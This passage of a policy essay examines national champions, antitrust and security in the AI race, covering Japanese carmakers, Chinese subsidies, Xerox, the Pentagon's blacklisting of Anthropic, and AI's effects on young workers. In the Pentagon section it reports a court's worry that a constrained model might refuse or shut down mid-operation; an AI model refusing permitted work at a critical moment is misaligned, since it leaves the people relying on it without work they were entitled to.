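A government can protect a whole industry from foreigners without choosing a winner among its own firms. Japan did this with cars, although its officials had wanted to restrict competition at home too. In 1961 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry decided that the country had too many carmakers to compete with General Motors and Ford. It proposed sorting them into three groups, each limited to certain kinds of vehicle, and discouraging newcomers. The carmakers resisted, and parliament never passed the bill that would have let the ministry carry out the plan. Honda, which then made motorcycles, hurried to launch its first car and truck in 1963 before the government could keep it out.

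The ministry did help arrange one large merger, between Nissan and Prince in 1966. Otherwise the companies kept competing, and by the 1980s several of them, including Honda, were taking sales from the American firms the ministry had feared. All of them had grown up behind tariffs and limits on foreign investment. So the case supports protecting a young industry but counts against choosing champions within it. Nobody can know how three merged groups would have done, and Toyota might have succeeded under any plan.

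A broader study suggests that cars were typical. In 2001 Mariko Sakakibara and Michael Porter compared Japanese industries and found that those with fiercer competition at home, judged by how much companies' market shares shifted, tended to hold larger shares of world exports.

#### Subsidies in China

The economist Philippe Aghion and five co-authors asked in 2015 whether government support works better in competitive industries. They studied subsidies, tax holidays, cheap loans and tariffs, using data on all of China's medium-sized and large industrial companies from 1998 to 2007. They measured competition with the Lerner index, which is the gap between price and marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) as a share of the price. A company that sells a pump for $100 and could make one more for $80 has an index of 0.2. Under perfect competition the index would be zero.

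Aghion and his co-authors found that government support raised productivity growth when it went to competitive industries. It worked better when officials spread it across many companies in an industry or directed it to younger and more productive ones. Their explanation is that a firm can escape competition by moving to a less competitive market or by improving its product. Support leads more firms to stay in an industry, and if they are closely matched, each has a strong reason to innovate.

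This is some of the best evidence against concentrating support on a champion, and it comes from a country that American officials often accuse of doing so. But Chinese officials may have sent money to competitive industries that were about to grow anyway, which would make the support look more effective than it was. A productive pump industry also doesn't necessarily make a country secure, though the result should worry a government that funds one champion in the hope of better technology.

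#### When security policy hurts the economy

In a draft paper, Quah (2025), in *Correlating Economic and National Security Under Intensifying Great Power Rivalry*, uses a mathematical model to separate security policies that help industry from those that harm it. A subsidy for a technology with both civilian and military uses would be of the helpful kind. Blocking a foreign investment that would have created jobs would be of the harmful kind. The government has a fixed budget and tries to maximise

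(1 − *λ*)*y* + *λS*,

where *y* is economic performance, *S* is security, and *λ* is how much the country worries about security, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (about nothing else). At low levels of worry, the government spends its whole budget on policies that help industry. More worry changes nothing until *λ* reaches a threshold. Then the government suddenly moves some of its money to policies that harm industry, because their extra security now seems worth the cost.

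Quah then adds a second great power and assumes that each matches the other's level of worry. If one crosses the threshold, the other follows, and both end up poorer but no safer. This is a version of the security dilemma in which the damage is economic.

The model is useful for thinking about champions because government support for domestic companies could have opposite effects on the industry. A government that buys AI from several domestic companies strengthens the industry, while one that shields a single company from the others may weaken it. But Quah assumes that every such policy makes the country that adopts it more secure, other things being equal, and whether protecting a champion does so is disputed.

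### Did antitrust law cost America the copier industry?

Supporters of large firms have their own cautionary tale in Xerox, which sold the first successful plain-paper copier in 1959. Protected by its patents, Xerox still held nearly the whole American market when the FTC accused it of monopolisation in the early 1970s. It settled in 1975 and agreed to license its copier patents to competitors on easy terms. It then lost much of the market, largely to Japanese companies such as Canon and Ricoh.

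Robert Atkinson, the president of ITIF, blames the long antitrust case for paralysing Xerox and causing it to lose its lead to foreign companies. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, repeated this argument in July 2025 as a warning against breaking up Google and other technology companies. R Street acknowledges that American customers got cheaper copiers.

The timing fits this story only partly. In 1968 Canon announced a method of plain-paper copying designed to avoid Xerox's patents, and it began selling a copier that used this method in 1970. Japanese companies also concentrated on small, cheap machines, which Xerox had neglected because it earned so much from renting out large ones. At the end of the 1970s, Xerox's managers found that Japanese firms were selling copiers for about what it cost Xerox to make them. A licence can help a competitor enter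 a market, but it doesn't explain a cost gap that large.

Still, Atkinson is right that antitrust remedies can help foreign rivals, a risk that defenders of antitrust law tend to overlook. The order opened Xerox's patents to both American and foreign companies, and the foreign ones were better placed to use them. If a court made an American AI company share its technology with any company that wanted it, Chinese developers might gain the most. A judge can avoid this by limiting who qualifies for access, as the judge in the Google search case did with search data. The Xerox case is therefore a better argument for designing remedies carefully than for leaving monopolies alone. Xerox's high costs suggest that years without serious competition had also done it some harm.

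### Big Tech and China

In *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (2020), Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, makes the fullest case that breaking up large technology companies would improve security. He calls the usual argument for protecting them "backwards".

He argues in part that having only a few large companies leads to less competition and therefore less innovation. He also argues that the government comes to depend on a handful of contractors for military supplies, and that money that could have gone to research goes to monopoly profits.

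The history of AT&T gives this some support. Martin Watzinger and co-authors studied the 1956 settlement that made the company license its patents, and found that other firms, mostly young and small, then built more inventions on them. The gains came outside telephone equipment, where AT&T still kept competitors out. The defence evidence supports Sitaraman less, since Carril and Duggan found less competition after the mergers but no clear rise in what the government paid.

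Sitaraman also argued that the largest American companies were not really competing with China on their country's behalf. In 2020 many of them worked there or wanted to. Google had announced an AI centre in Beijing, Microsoft had made a version of Windows for the Chinese government, and Apple assembled its phones in China. Sitaraman thought that such work probably helped the Chinese military, since Chinese companies may have to share technology with it. The work also gave Beijing a way to put pressure on the companies, and through them on Washington. If there were many smaller companies, at least some would stay out of China.

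He considers the opposite possibility, that a rich monopolist could afford to turn down Chinese business while small firms with thin profits could not. He rejects it because the giant firms of the time were eager for more Chinese business.

That was a fair description of 2020, but it fits today's AI developers less well. OpenAI and Anthropic both bar Chinese customers, even though their part of the industry is among the most concentrated. The description fits Nvidia much better. Sitaraman warned that a company hoping to sell more in China might lobby Washington against the national interest while presenting its case as sound economics. Nvidia has lobbied for permission to sell advanced chips there, although some of Trump's advisers sincerely believed that such sales served the country. So a company's business in China seems to matter more than its size, and export controls address that business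 more directly than a break-up would.

R Street and ITIF reply that the companies with the most capital are best placed to build advanced AI. R Street put the largest technology firms' planned AI investment for 2025 at $320 billion. It adds that large companies encourage start-ups by buying them, and sometimes invest in firms that may displace them. It thinks antitrust law should still apply to large companies, but that enforcers should correct particular violations and consider foreign competition, especially from China.

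Foreign competition puts pressure on American companies in markets where customers can freely choose a Chinese product. Cheap Chinese models may well hold down what a shop or a software firm pays for AI. But the Pentagon can't buy those models, so the OECD's warning about shut-out foreign suppliers applies, and Chinese rivals put little competitive pressure on the Pentagon's suppliers. The argument from global rivalry is therefore weakest in the defense market, where security matters most.

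### A security test for antitrust cases

Two studies from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, propose ways to settle these arguments case by case. Earlier in November 2026, Pearl argued in *National Security Cannot Be an Afterthought in Antitrust Enforcement* (2026) that antitrust remedies can change America's technological position relative to China. He wants national security experts to assess those effects before the government commits to a case.

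*National Security and Competition Policy* (Surnow, 2026), published later that month, examines the evidence on innovation, military purchasing and national champions. Surnow proposes a standard with two tests, which officials would use to work out what an antitrust action would mean for security and whether that justifies going beyond the consumer welfare standard. American courts have followed the consumer welfare standard since the late 1970s. It treats a merger or business practice as harmful if it leaves customers worse off, usually through higher prices or lower quality.

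The defence mergers show why someone might want to consider security as well as prices. They did little measurable harm to prices, but they look much worse when judged by whether the Pentagon can find a second missile maker in a crisis. A security test could therefore lead to stricter enforcement as easily as to leniency, provided that officials also consider what happens if they leave a dominant company alone. Pearl's emphasis on the consequences of enforcement risks neglecting the consequences of inaction.

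The timing of a security assessment also matters. Hewlett Packard Enterprise took its security argument to intelligence officials after the Justice Department had sued, and the public learned of it only because several states went to court. An assessment made before the lawsuit, and published as far as secrecy allows, would have been easier to check. It would still matter who wrote it, because officials who rely on a company every day have reasons to protect it, as the Defense Department did with AT&T in the 1950s.

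### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, an AI supplier the Pentagon depended on, refused the Pentagon's terms for using its Claude models. Anthropic's $200 million contract covered classified work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

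Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates of the dispute from a later court opinion. On 24 February Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Hegseth also told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, and Trump banned the company's products across the government.

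Officials normally use such powers against suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Hegseth said the company's restrictions could compromise military operations.

#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views on AI safety, through what she called an "empty invocation of national security". She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

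On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Anthropic's head of public-sector work had testified that the company could not switch Claude off or change it on classified systems without the Pentagon's knowledge. If so, the remaining danger is that the model itself might refuse a task at a bad moment. The Pentagon could at least partly discover this by testing the model.

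The judges disagreed mainly about what counts as a supply chain risk. The law, passed in 2018, covers attempts to sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean operating or controlling something skilfully, so a supplier's motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by hostile actors. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk if it can enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considers too restrictive.

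Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

#### Would more suppliers have changed the outcome?

The Pentagon already had other possible suppliers. OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that month that the transition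 was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk.

At the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal. Vincent (2026) described this as a long-awaited step in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. In September, officials expected to finish moving all classified work off Claude by October, about a month after the 180-day deadline (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

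With more suppliers, the Pentagon would probably have been less willing to accept Anthropic's limits, because it could have replaced Claude sooner. It might have changed its position if several leading companies had insisted on the same limits. They would have had to do so independently, because an agreement among competitors on what terms to offer a customer could break antitrust law.

For the military, having several suppliers worked, but the change still took about seven months, which would be a long time in a war. In an emergency, a second model already installed and approved for classified work helps more than having other companies in the market.

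The case for the blacklist is also weaker because the Pentagon has other suppliers. Like any customer that dislikes a supplier's terms, it can let the contract end and buy elsewhere, and Judge Lin's ruling left it free to do that. There is a security reason to keep Claude out of contractors' work on military systems if the model might fail there. It is much harder to see a security reason to forbid those contractors from using Claude in their other business.

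The dispute could now reduce the number of companies willing to sell to the military. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that the appeals court's ruling turns ordinary licence terms into a reason for exclusion and makes government work riskier for commercial firms. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials made a similar argument to the court, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026). CCIA's members have an obvious interest in saying so, and the contracts that OpenAI, Google and xAI have taken suggest that the largest developers aren't deterred, though a start-up with one product and no legal department might be.

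## What does the race mean for workers?

An AI policy built around rivalry with China can speed up the adoption of AI, give opponents of labour rules a new argument, strengthen a few large firms as employers and sellers, and create jobs in construction, chip factories and defence. AI would cause much of this without any rivalry, so attributing job losses or gains to the race requires evidence that they would not have happened with the same technology and no rival.

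### Telling the race from the technology

#### Adoption

The race would be responsible for faster adoption if AI use rose more quickly among firms that security policy pushes to adopt it, such as military contractors, than among similar firms that the policy doesn't affect. The armed forces are a clear case, since Hegseth has ordered them to adopt new models quickly.

Elsewhere, the evidence mostly points to AI itself, rather than the race, as the cause of changes for workers. Denmark isn't in an AI race with China, yet *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) reports that the share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15 per cent in 2023 to 43 per cent in 2025. But Danish firms can buy American models, so if rivalry with China made those models better or cheaper, it also sped up adoption in Denmark.

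Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. Fortune reported in December, citing Census Bureau figures, that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms.

#### Labour rules

Employers opposed labour rules long before AI existed, so a company mentioning China while it fights one is weak evidence that the race affects those rules. It would be better evidence if a lawmaker who had supported a rule dropped it because of China, or if a rule passed where nobody raised China and failed where somebody did.

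#### Market power

Evidence that the race harms workers by concentrating markets would be a merger or exclusive contract that officials allowed for security reasons, followed by lower pay or higher prices than in similar markets. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper may be such a case, but it is too recent to know how it affected pay.

#### New jobs

A job counts as an effect of the race only if the project that created it would not exist without the government's security policy. Most data centre jobs do not count, because private companies are building the centres to meet demand for AI.

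Building workers have benefited from data centres. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that data-centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in non-residential construction. Excluding data centres, private non-residential construction spending in June was nearly 8 per cent lower than a year earlier. One branch of the electricians' union in northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices. Much of this work will end once the data centres are built.

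Jobs in chip factories are easier to attribute to the race. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022 largely to compete with China and depend less on factories in Asia. The Commerce Department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for three plants in Arizona, where it expected about 6,000 permanent jobs. That is up to $1.1 million per job, a very high price for a jobs programme, though it may be a fair one for insurance against losing Taiwan's factories. TSMC had announced the first plant in 2020, before the act, but American officials had already been pressing it to build there for security reasons.

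### What AI has done to jobs and pay

#### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known American evidence comes from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) followed workers' monthly pay records and sorted occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could do or speed up their tasks. Software engineering and customer service are highly exposed. After controlling for firm-wide changes, the paper found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell 16 per cent in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones.

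*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) presents an update by the same three researchers, who found that the gap had widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026 on the same measure. This doesn't mean that 19 per cent of the jobs have gone. If young people's employment had started at 100 in both more and less exposed occupations and grown to 110 in the less exposed ones, a 19 per cent gap would put the more exposed ones at about 89, and nearly half of the gap would come from that growth.

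Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has changed little. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the task itself, and employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists the worker. Employment has fallen for young people in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while it has risen for experienced people in jobs that rely on practice.

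Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen do not claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and when they account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the gap also opened before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. They compared the change in young workers' employment in exposed jobs with the change in other jobs, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. In government records of employment by industry in 21 states, young workers fell behind by about 16 per cent between 2022 and the end of 2025. In a national household survey, they fell behind by about 12 per cent, but the estimate drops to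 an uncertain 2 per cent if each occupation in each state counts equally, whatever its size.

Meng and Chen then repeated the calculation for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermath, and found falls of about 15 and 18 per cent. So declines this large can happen to young workers in these industries without any AI. But older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in both recessions, whereas this time their employment has held up. An ordinary slump doesn't explain that difference, so AI could be a cause, though the comparison doesn't prove it.

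#### Graduates' unemployment

Nothing similar has appeared in unemployment figures. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses household survey data up to August 2026 to study Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. Unemployment in this group always rises in summer, when new graduates start looking for work. In summer 2026 it rose no more than usual, and it did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

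This is compatible with the payroll results. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead adds to the gap in exposed jobs but isn't unemployed. The survey results make mass unemployment among graduates unlikely so far, but they give little evidence of whether graduates are getting the jobs they trained for.

#### Firms that adopt AI

Studies of individual firms get closer to AI's effect because they record which firms use it. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, at Denmark's central bank, measured how far employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 departed from its earlier trend, then compared this with firms in the same industry that reported no AI use. By late 2025, employment at the adopters had fallen about 11 per cent further below its earlier trend than at the other firms.

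At Danish firms that adopted AI, employment in occupations exposed to it fell to about 25 per cent below its earlier path, compared with 7 per cent in other occupations. The whole decline came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not dismiss more. Wages did not change. Total Danish employment shows no clear effect. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, took this to mean that people these firms would have hired had found work elsewhere.

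In an earlier Danish study, from 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official pay records. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. But the records ended in 2024, when, by the central bank's estimates, the gap between adopters and other firms was still small.

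American firms seem to show the opposite. *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) reports on more than 21,000 companies that use the business-payments firm Ramp. Those that spent heavily on AI increased their headcount by about 10 per cent over the next two years, and their entry-level headcount by 12 per cent. Light users of AI showed no significant change.

Neither result shows cause and effect. The American adopters were already growing faster than other firms and were more likely to have venture capital, so they may have bought AI because they were expanding. A Danish firm that planned to hire less may have bought AI to help it manage with fewer new workers. The central bank adjusts for each firm's earlier growth, which makes its estimate somewhat more convincing, but no statistical method can fully adjust for a plan the owner made in 2023.

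The balance of evidence suggests that AI has reduced hiring of young people into some jobs exposed to it, with little effect so far on total employment or pay. If that is right, the Danish results are also evidence against blaming the race, because the same thing has happened in Denmark, which is barely taking part.

### Who gets the savings?

Suppose a service costs $100 to provide, including $80 in pay, and competing firms sell it for $100. AI then cuts the cost to $40, including $20 in pay. Assume that quality, wages and the amount sold stay the same.

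If every firm can use the AI on equal terms, competition pushes the price down towards $40 and buyers save up to $60. If only one firm has the AI and its rivals still can't sell for less than $100, that firm can charge just under $100 and keep almost $60.

| Per unit of service | Before AI | AI with strong competition | AI with one dominant firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $40 | About $100 |
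| Pay | $80 | $20 | $20 |
| Other costs | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Profit | $0 | $0 | About $60 |
| Pay as a share of the price | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Three-quarters of the work disappears in both cases, and the displaced worker loses the job whether buyers or shareholders get the money.

In practice, buyers purchase more when the price falls, so the dominant firm may charge less than $100. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, reaching zero at $140, profit is highest at $90, halfway between the $40 cost and $140. The firm then makes $50 on each unit and buyers save $10. Extra sales can also save some jobs. Each unit now needs a quarter of the labour, so sales would have to quadruple to bring back all the jobs. That is unlikely, but more likely at a price of $40 than at $90.

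The savings can also go to the company that sells the AI. If many firms offer the service but only one developer can supply the AI, that developer can charge the firms nearly $60 a unit, and the price of the service stays close to $100 however hard they compete. Developers are interested in this money. *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, a critical article in the left-wing magazine *In These Times*, reports that Anthropic's stock market filing implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, based largely on the pay of the world's knowledge workers. For now, competition between developers, including cheap Chinese ones, limits what any of them can charge.

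#### Dominant firms and the labour share

The labour share is the part of national or company income that goes to workers as pay. In a 2020 paper on "superstar" firms, the economists David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz, Christina Patterson and John Van Reenen found that the labour share fell most in the American industries where sales became most concentrated. This was mostly because sales had moved to large firms that already paid out less of their income as wages, while the typical firm had not cut its workers' share by much.

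Some researchers think dominant firms grew mainly because they were more productive, so a falling labour share doesn't prove that a firm has abused its power. A firm that grows because the government shields it could also lower the labour share without being more productive.

Anthropic has published a scenario in which labour's share of American income falls from 60 per cent to 45 per cent by 2030, according to In These Times. In this scenario, the most extreme of three, nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. Four years of such growth would make the economy about 75 per cent larger, so total pay would rise by roughly 31 per cent even though labour's share fell. But people without jobs would get none of that increase unless someone shared it with them.

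#### Employers with little competition

A firm can also hold down pay if its workers have few other employers to choose from. José Azar, Ioana Marinescu and Marshall Steinbaum used online job advertisements to calculate an HHI for each occupation and area, based on employers' shares of vacancies. Moving from the 25th percentile of concentration to the 75th was associated with a fall in advertised pay of between 5 and 17 per cent, depending on the method.

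Places with few employers may differ in other ways, so mergers are a better test of whether concentration holds down wages. Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt studied American hospital mergers and found slower wage growth only where the merger greatly increased concentration, and only for workers whose skills suited hospitals, such as nurses. Cleaners and kitchen staff, who could work elsewhere, were not noticeably affected. By this logic, a merger between national champions would pose the greatest risk to the wages of specialists such as missile engineers or chip designers.

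The best AI researchers currently have more bargaining power than the companies that employ them, but only as long as companies keep competing for them. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees who accused them of agreeing not to recruit each other's staff.

### China in disputes over jobs

American lawmakers have openly cited China in debates over driverless vehicles. In July 2023 a House subcommittee held a hearing on self-driving legislation whose official title ended with "and Beating China". But carmakers and technology companies had been asking Congress for such a law since at least 2017, so China looks more like an extra argument than the reason for their campaign. The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, wants to keep people at the wheel. Its California branch sued several state agencies in August 2026, according to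 *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

Unions can also invoke the rivalry with China. EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the Teamsters endorsed a bill to restrict vehicles and connected-car technology linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill has a real security purpose, since a connected car can collect data on its surroundings. It would also protect American workers from some foreign competition, though not from an American company that wants to replace its drivers.

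The race argument threatens a labour rule more directly in the federal campaign against state AI laws. Trump's order of December 2025 singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that covers hiring decisions, but the specific objection in the order was that the law might force AI models to give false answers.

Labour rules also fail for reasons unrelated to the race. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed California's "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. He objected that it was too broad and would burden businesses that used even harmless software. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the White House repeatedly rebuffed Republican lawmakers who wanted to restrain AI because of job losses and risks to children. Competition with China may have been part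 of the reason, but so may the administration's general dislike of regulation.

These cases are fewer than the amount of talk about the race would suggest, and disputes about jobs have usually turned on cost.

### AI and jobs in the 2026 elections

*It's Time to Build the Breakwater* (Kinder, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and only 5 per cent expect it to create more. Some candidates in the November 2026 congressional elections tried to make use of this pessimism. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue and linked it to jobs and the cost of living. Political groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate spent more than $50 million, but their advertisements mostly avoided mentioning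 AI.

A Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, spent $4 million attacking four Republicans who had voted for the 2025 budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws. Polls it had commissioned in their districts found that voters trusted Democrats over Republicans by seven to ten points to hold AI executives to account (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). Polls that a campaign pays for and releases are likely to favor its side.

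Democrats won both houses, but AI was probably not the main reason. In October, 84 per cent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim 2026) concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford 2026) adds that worries about AI probably added to voters' concern about issues that did matter, including the economy.

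Unions might have turned this anxiety into a campaign, but they disagree about AI. Building-trades unions want the data centres built. Their national federation announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 and a labour agreement for a data-centre campus in Michigan in April. Several of its member unions have fought proposals to halt construction. Tyler Turner, president of an office workers' union, replied that labour should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. The American Federation of Teachers trains teachers to use AI with money and help from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and doesn't support a national halt to construction. Mills Rodrigo thinks these divisions have kept union leaders from joining the roughly seven in ten Americans who oppose a data centre in their area.

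After the election, Congress considered a Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026) calls it a "backdoor bailout" that would speed up data-centre construction, override local powers and give electricity customers only token protection. Construction workers could reasonably see the bill as a source of jobs, at least while the data centres are being built.

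### Would workers be better off if the country won?

Supporters of speed can fairly say that workers have a stake in the result. If Chinese companies came to dominate AI and the industries that use it, American firms would lose sales and some of their employees would lose their jobs. In an earlier case, competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, according to a 2016 estimate by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three co-authors. A country with a shrinking industrial base also has less tax revenue to spend on defence or on the unemployed.

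Trade with China benefited the country on average and gave shoppers cheaper goods, but the government did little for the people who lost their jobs. Autor and three colleagues found in 2020 that the places most exposed to Chinese imports became more politically polarised and shifted towards Republican presidential candidates. Both parties have since turned away from free trade. A government that wants public support for AI over many years has reason not to leave the workers who lose out to cope alone.

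Voters can already slow the race. In November 2026 they passed more than 30 local and state measures to restrict data centres. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs has warned that temporary bans might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Public hostility can therefore deprive a country of compute, which is essential according to the race argument. The votes aren't evidence that job losses turned people against AI, because many people oppose data centres over their electricity bills.

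Helping displaced workers need not slow AI down. In the earlier example, the $60 saved on each unit equals the pay that workers lost, so at first the money only changes hands. The country becomes richer when those workers find other useful work. Helping them into new jobs therefore helps turn AI into economic strength, which gives a government that cares about its position against China another reason to do it.

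Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies for workers into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts", of which only the brakes necessarily slow AI down. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers need more bargaining power as their employers introduce AI. More bargaining power could delay some uses of AI, which is a drawback if speed matters. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the scale of job losses does not justify waiting.

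Many of the bills now before Congress would pay for retraining, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Another bill, from Senator Ron Wyden, would let people claim unemployment benefits for 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 per cent, compared with up to 26 weeks now (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026). It would also let more kinds of workers qualify.

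These bills are designed mainly for mass layoffs, whereas the studies so far suggest a fall in hiring. A slow decline in openings for young people might never push national unemployment to 8.5 per cent. Unemployment benefits also normally depend on past earnings, so a graduate who can't find a first job usually can't claim them.

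## Can a country have security without concentration?

A government that doesn't want to depend on a few protected AI companies has two broad choices. It can make the market more competitive, through antitrust remedies or the kind of rules that govern railways and telephone networks. Or it can own or control part of the industry itself, by building public data centres, holding shares, nationalising the developers or running a single national project. State control weakens the companies' owners, but it may pass their power to whoever runs the government.

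### Antitrust remedies with security conditions

Researchers on the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* project worry that an antitrust remedy, such as a break-up or an order to share data, could accidentally disrupt systems or oversight that matter for national security. They would keep the definition of illegal conduct unchanged and consider security only when designing the remedy. This approach would not help a company like Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which used security to argue against bringing a case.

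The institute calls the project exploratory. Suppose, for example, that a court wants to help the competitors of a developer that has illegally monopolised business AI. It could make the developer license its model's weights to two of them, but spies could then steal the weights from any of three companies. The court could instead order the developer to sell competitors access to the model over the internet on equal terms. The weights would stay with the developer, but the competitors would still depend on the company they hoped to displace.

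If a break-up required a developer to sell the division that does its classified work, the court could delay the sale until the buyer has security-cleared staff and premises approved for classified work. The 1982 settlement that broke up AT&T included a condition of this kind, which protected emergency communications.

The main weakness of antitrust remedies is that they are slow. More than nine years passed between the Justice Department's second suit against AT&T and the break-up, but a frontier model is out of date within months. Antitrust law also provides no remedy against a company that came to dominate just by having the best product.

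### Rules borrowed from public utilities

Rules can work faster if they apply before anyone has broken the law. Sitaraman and Narechania's *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* proposes adapting rules that governments have long used for railways, telephones and electricity. Like those industries, AI has economies of scale, and other businesses need it for their own work.

One of these rules, structural separation, bans a company from certain lines of business. In 1906 Congress stopped American railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, chiefly because a railway that owned a coal mine could overcharge competing mines. Sitaraman and Narechania would separate cloud computing from the businesses that depend on it. Google could then no longer rent computing power to Anthropic while selling a competing model. Such a ban is easy to enforce because a regulator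 only has to check which businesses a company is in. But Google first designed its chips for its own use, and they are now Nvidia's most serious competition. Splitting the company might make cloud computing fairer but reduce competition in chips.

An equal-access rule would let Google keep both businesses but require it to offer competitors the same terms it gives its own model developers. The rule has to cover prices too, or Google could keep competitors out by charging more than they could pay. Sitaraman and Narechania would extend the rule to chipmakers while chips are scarce. That would conflict with the priority a "DX" rating gives military orders.

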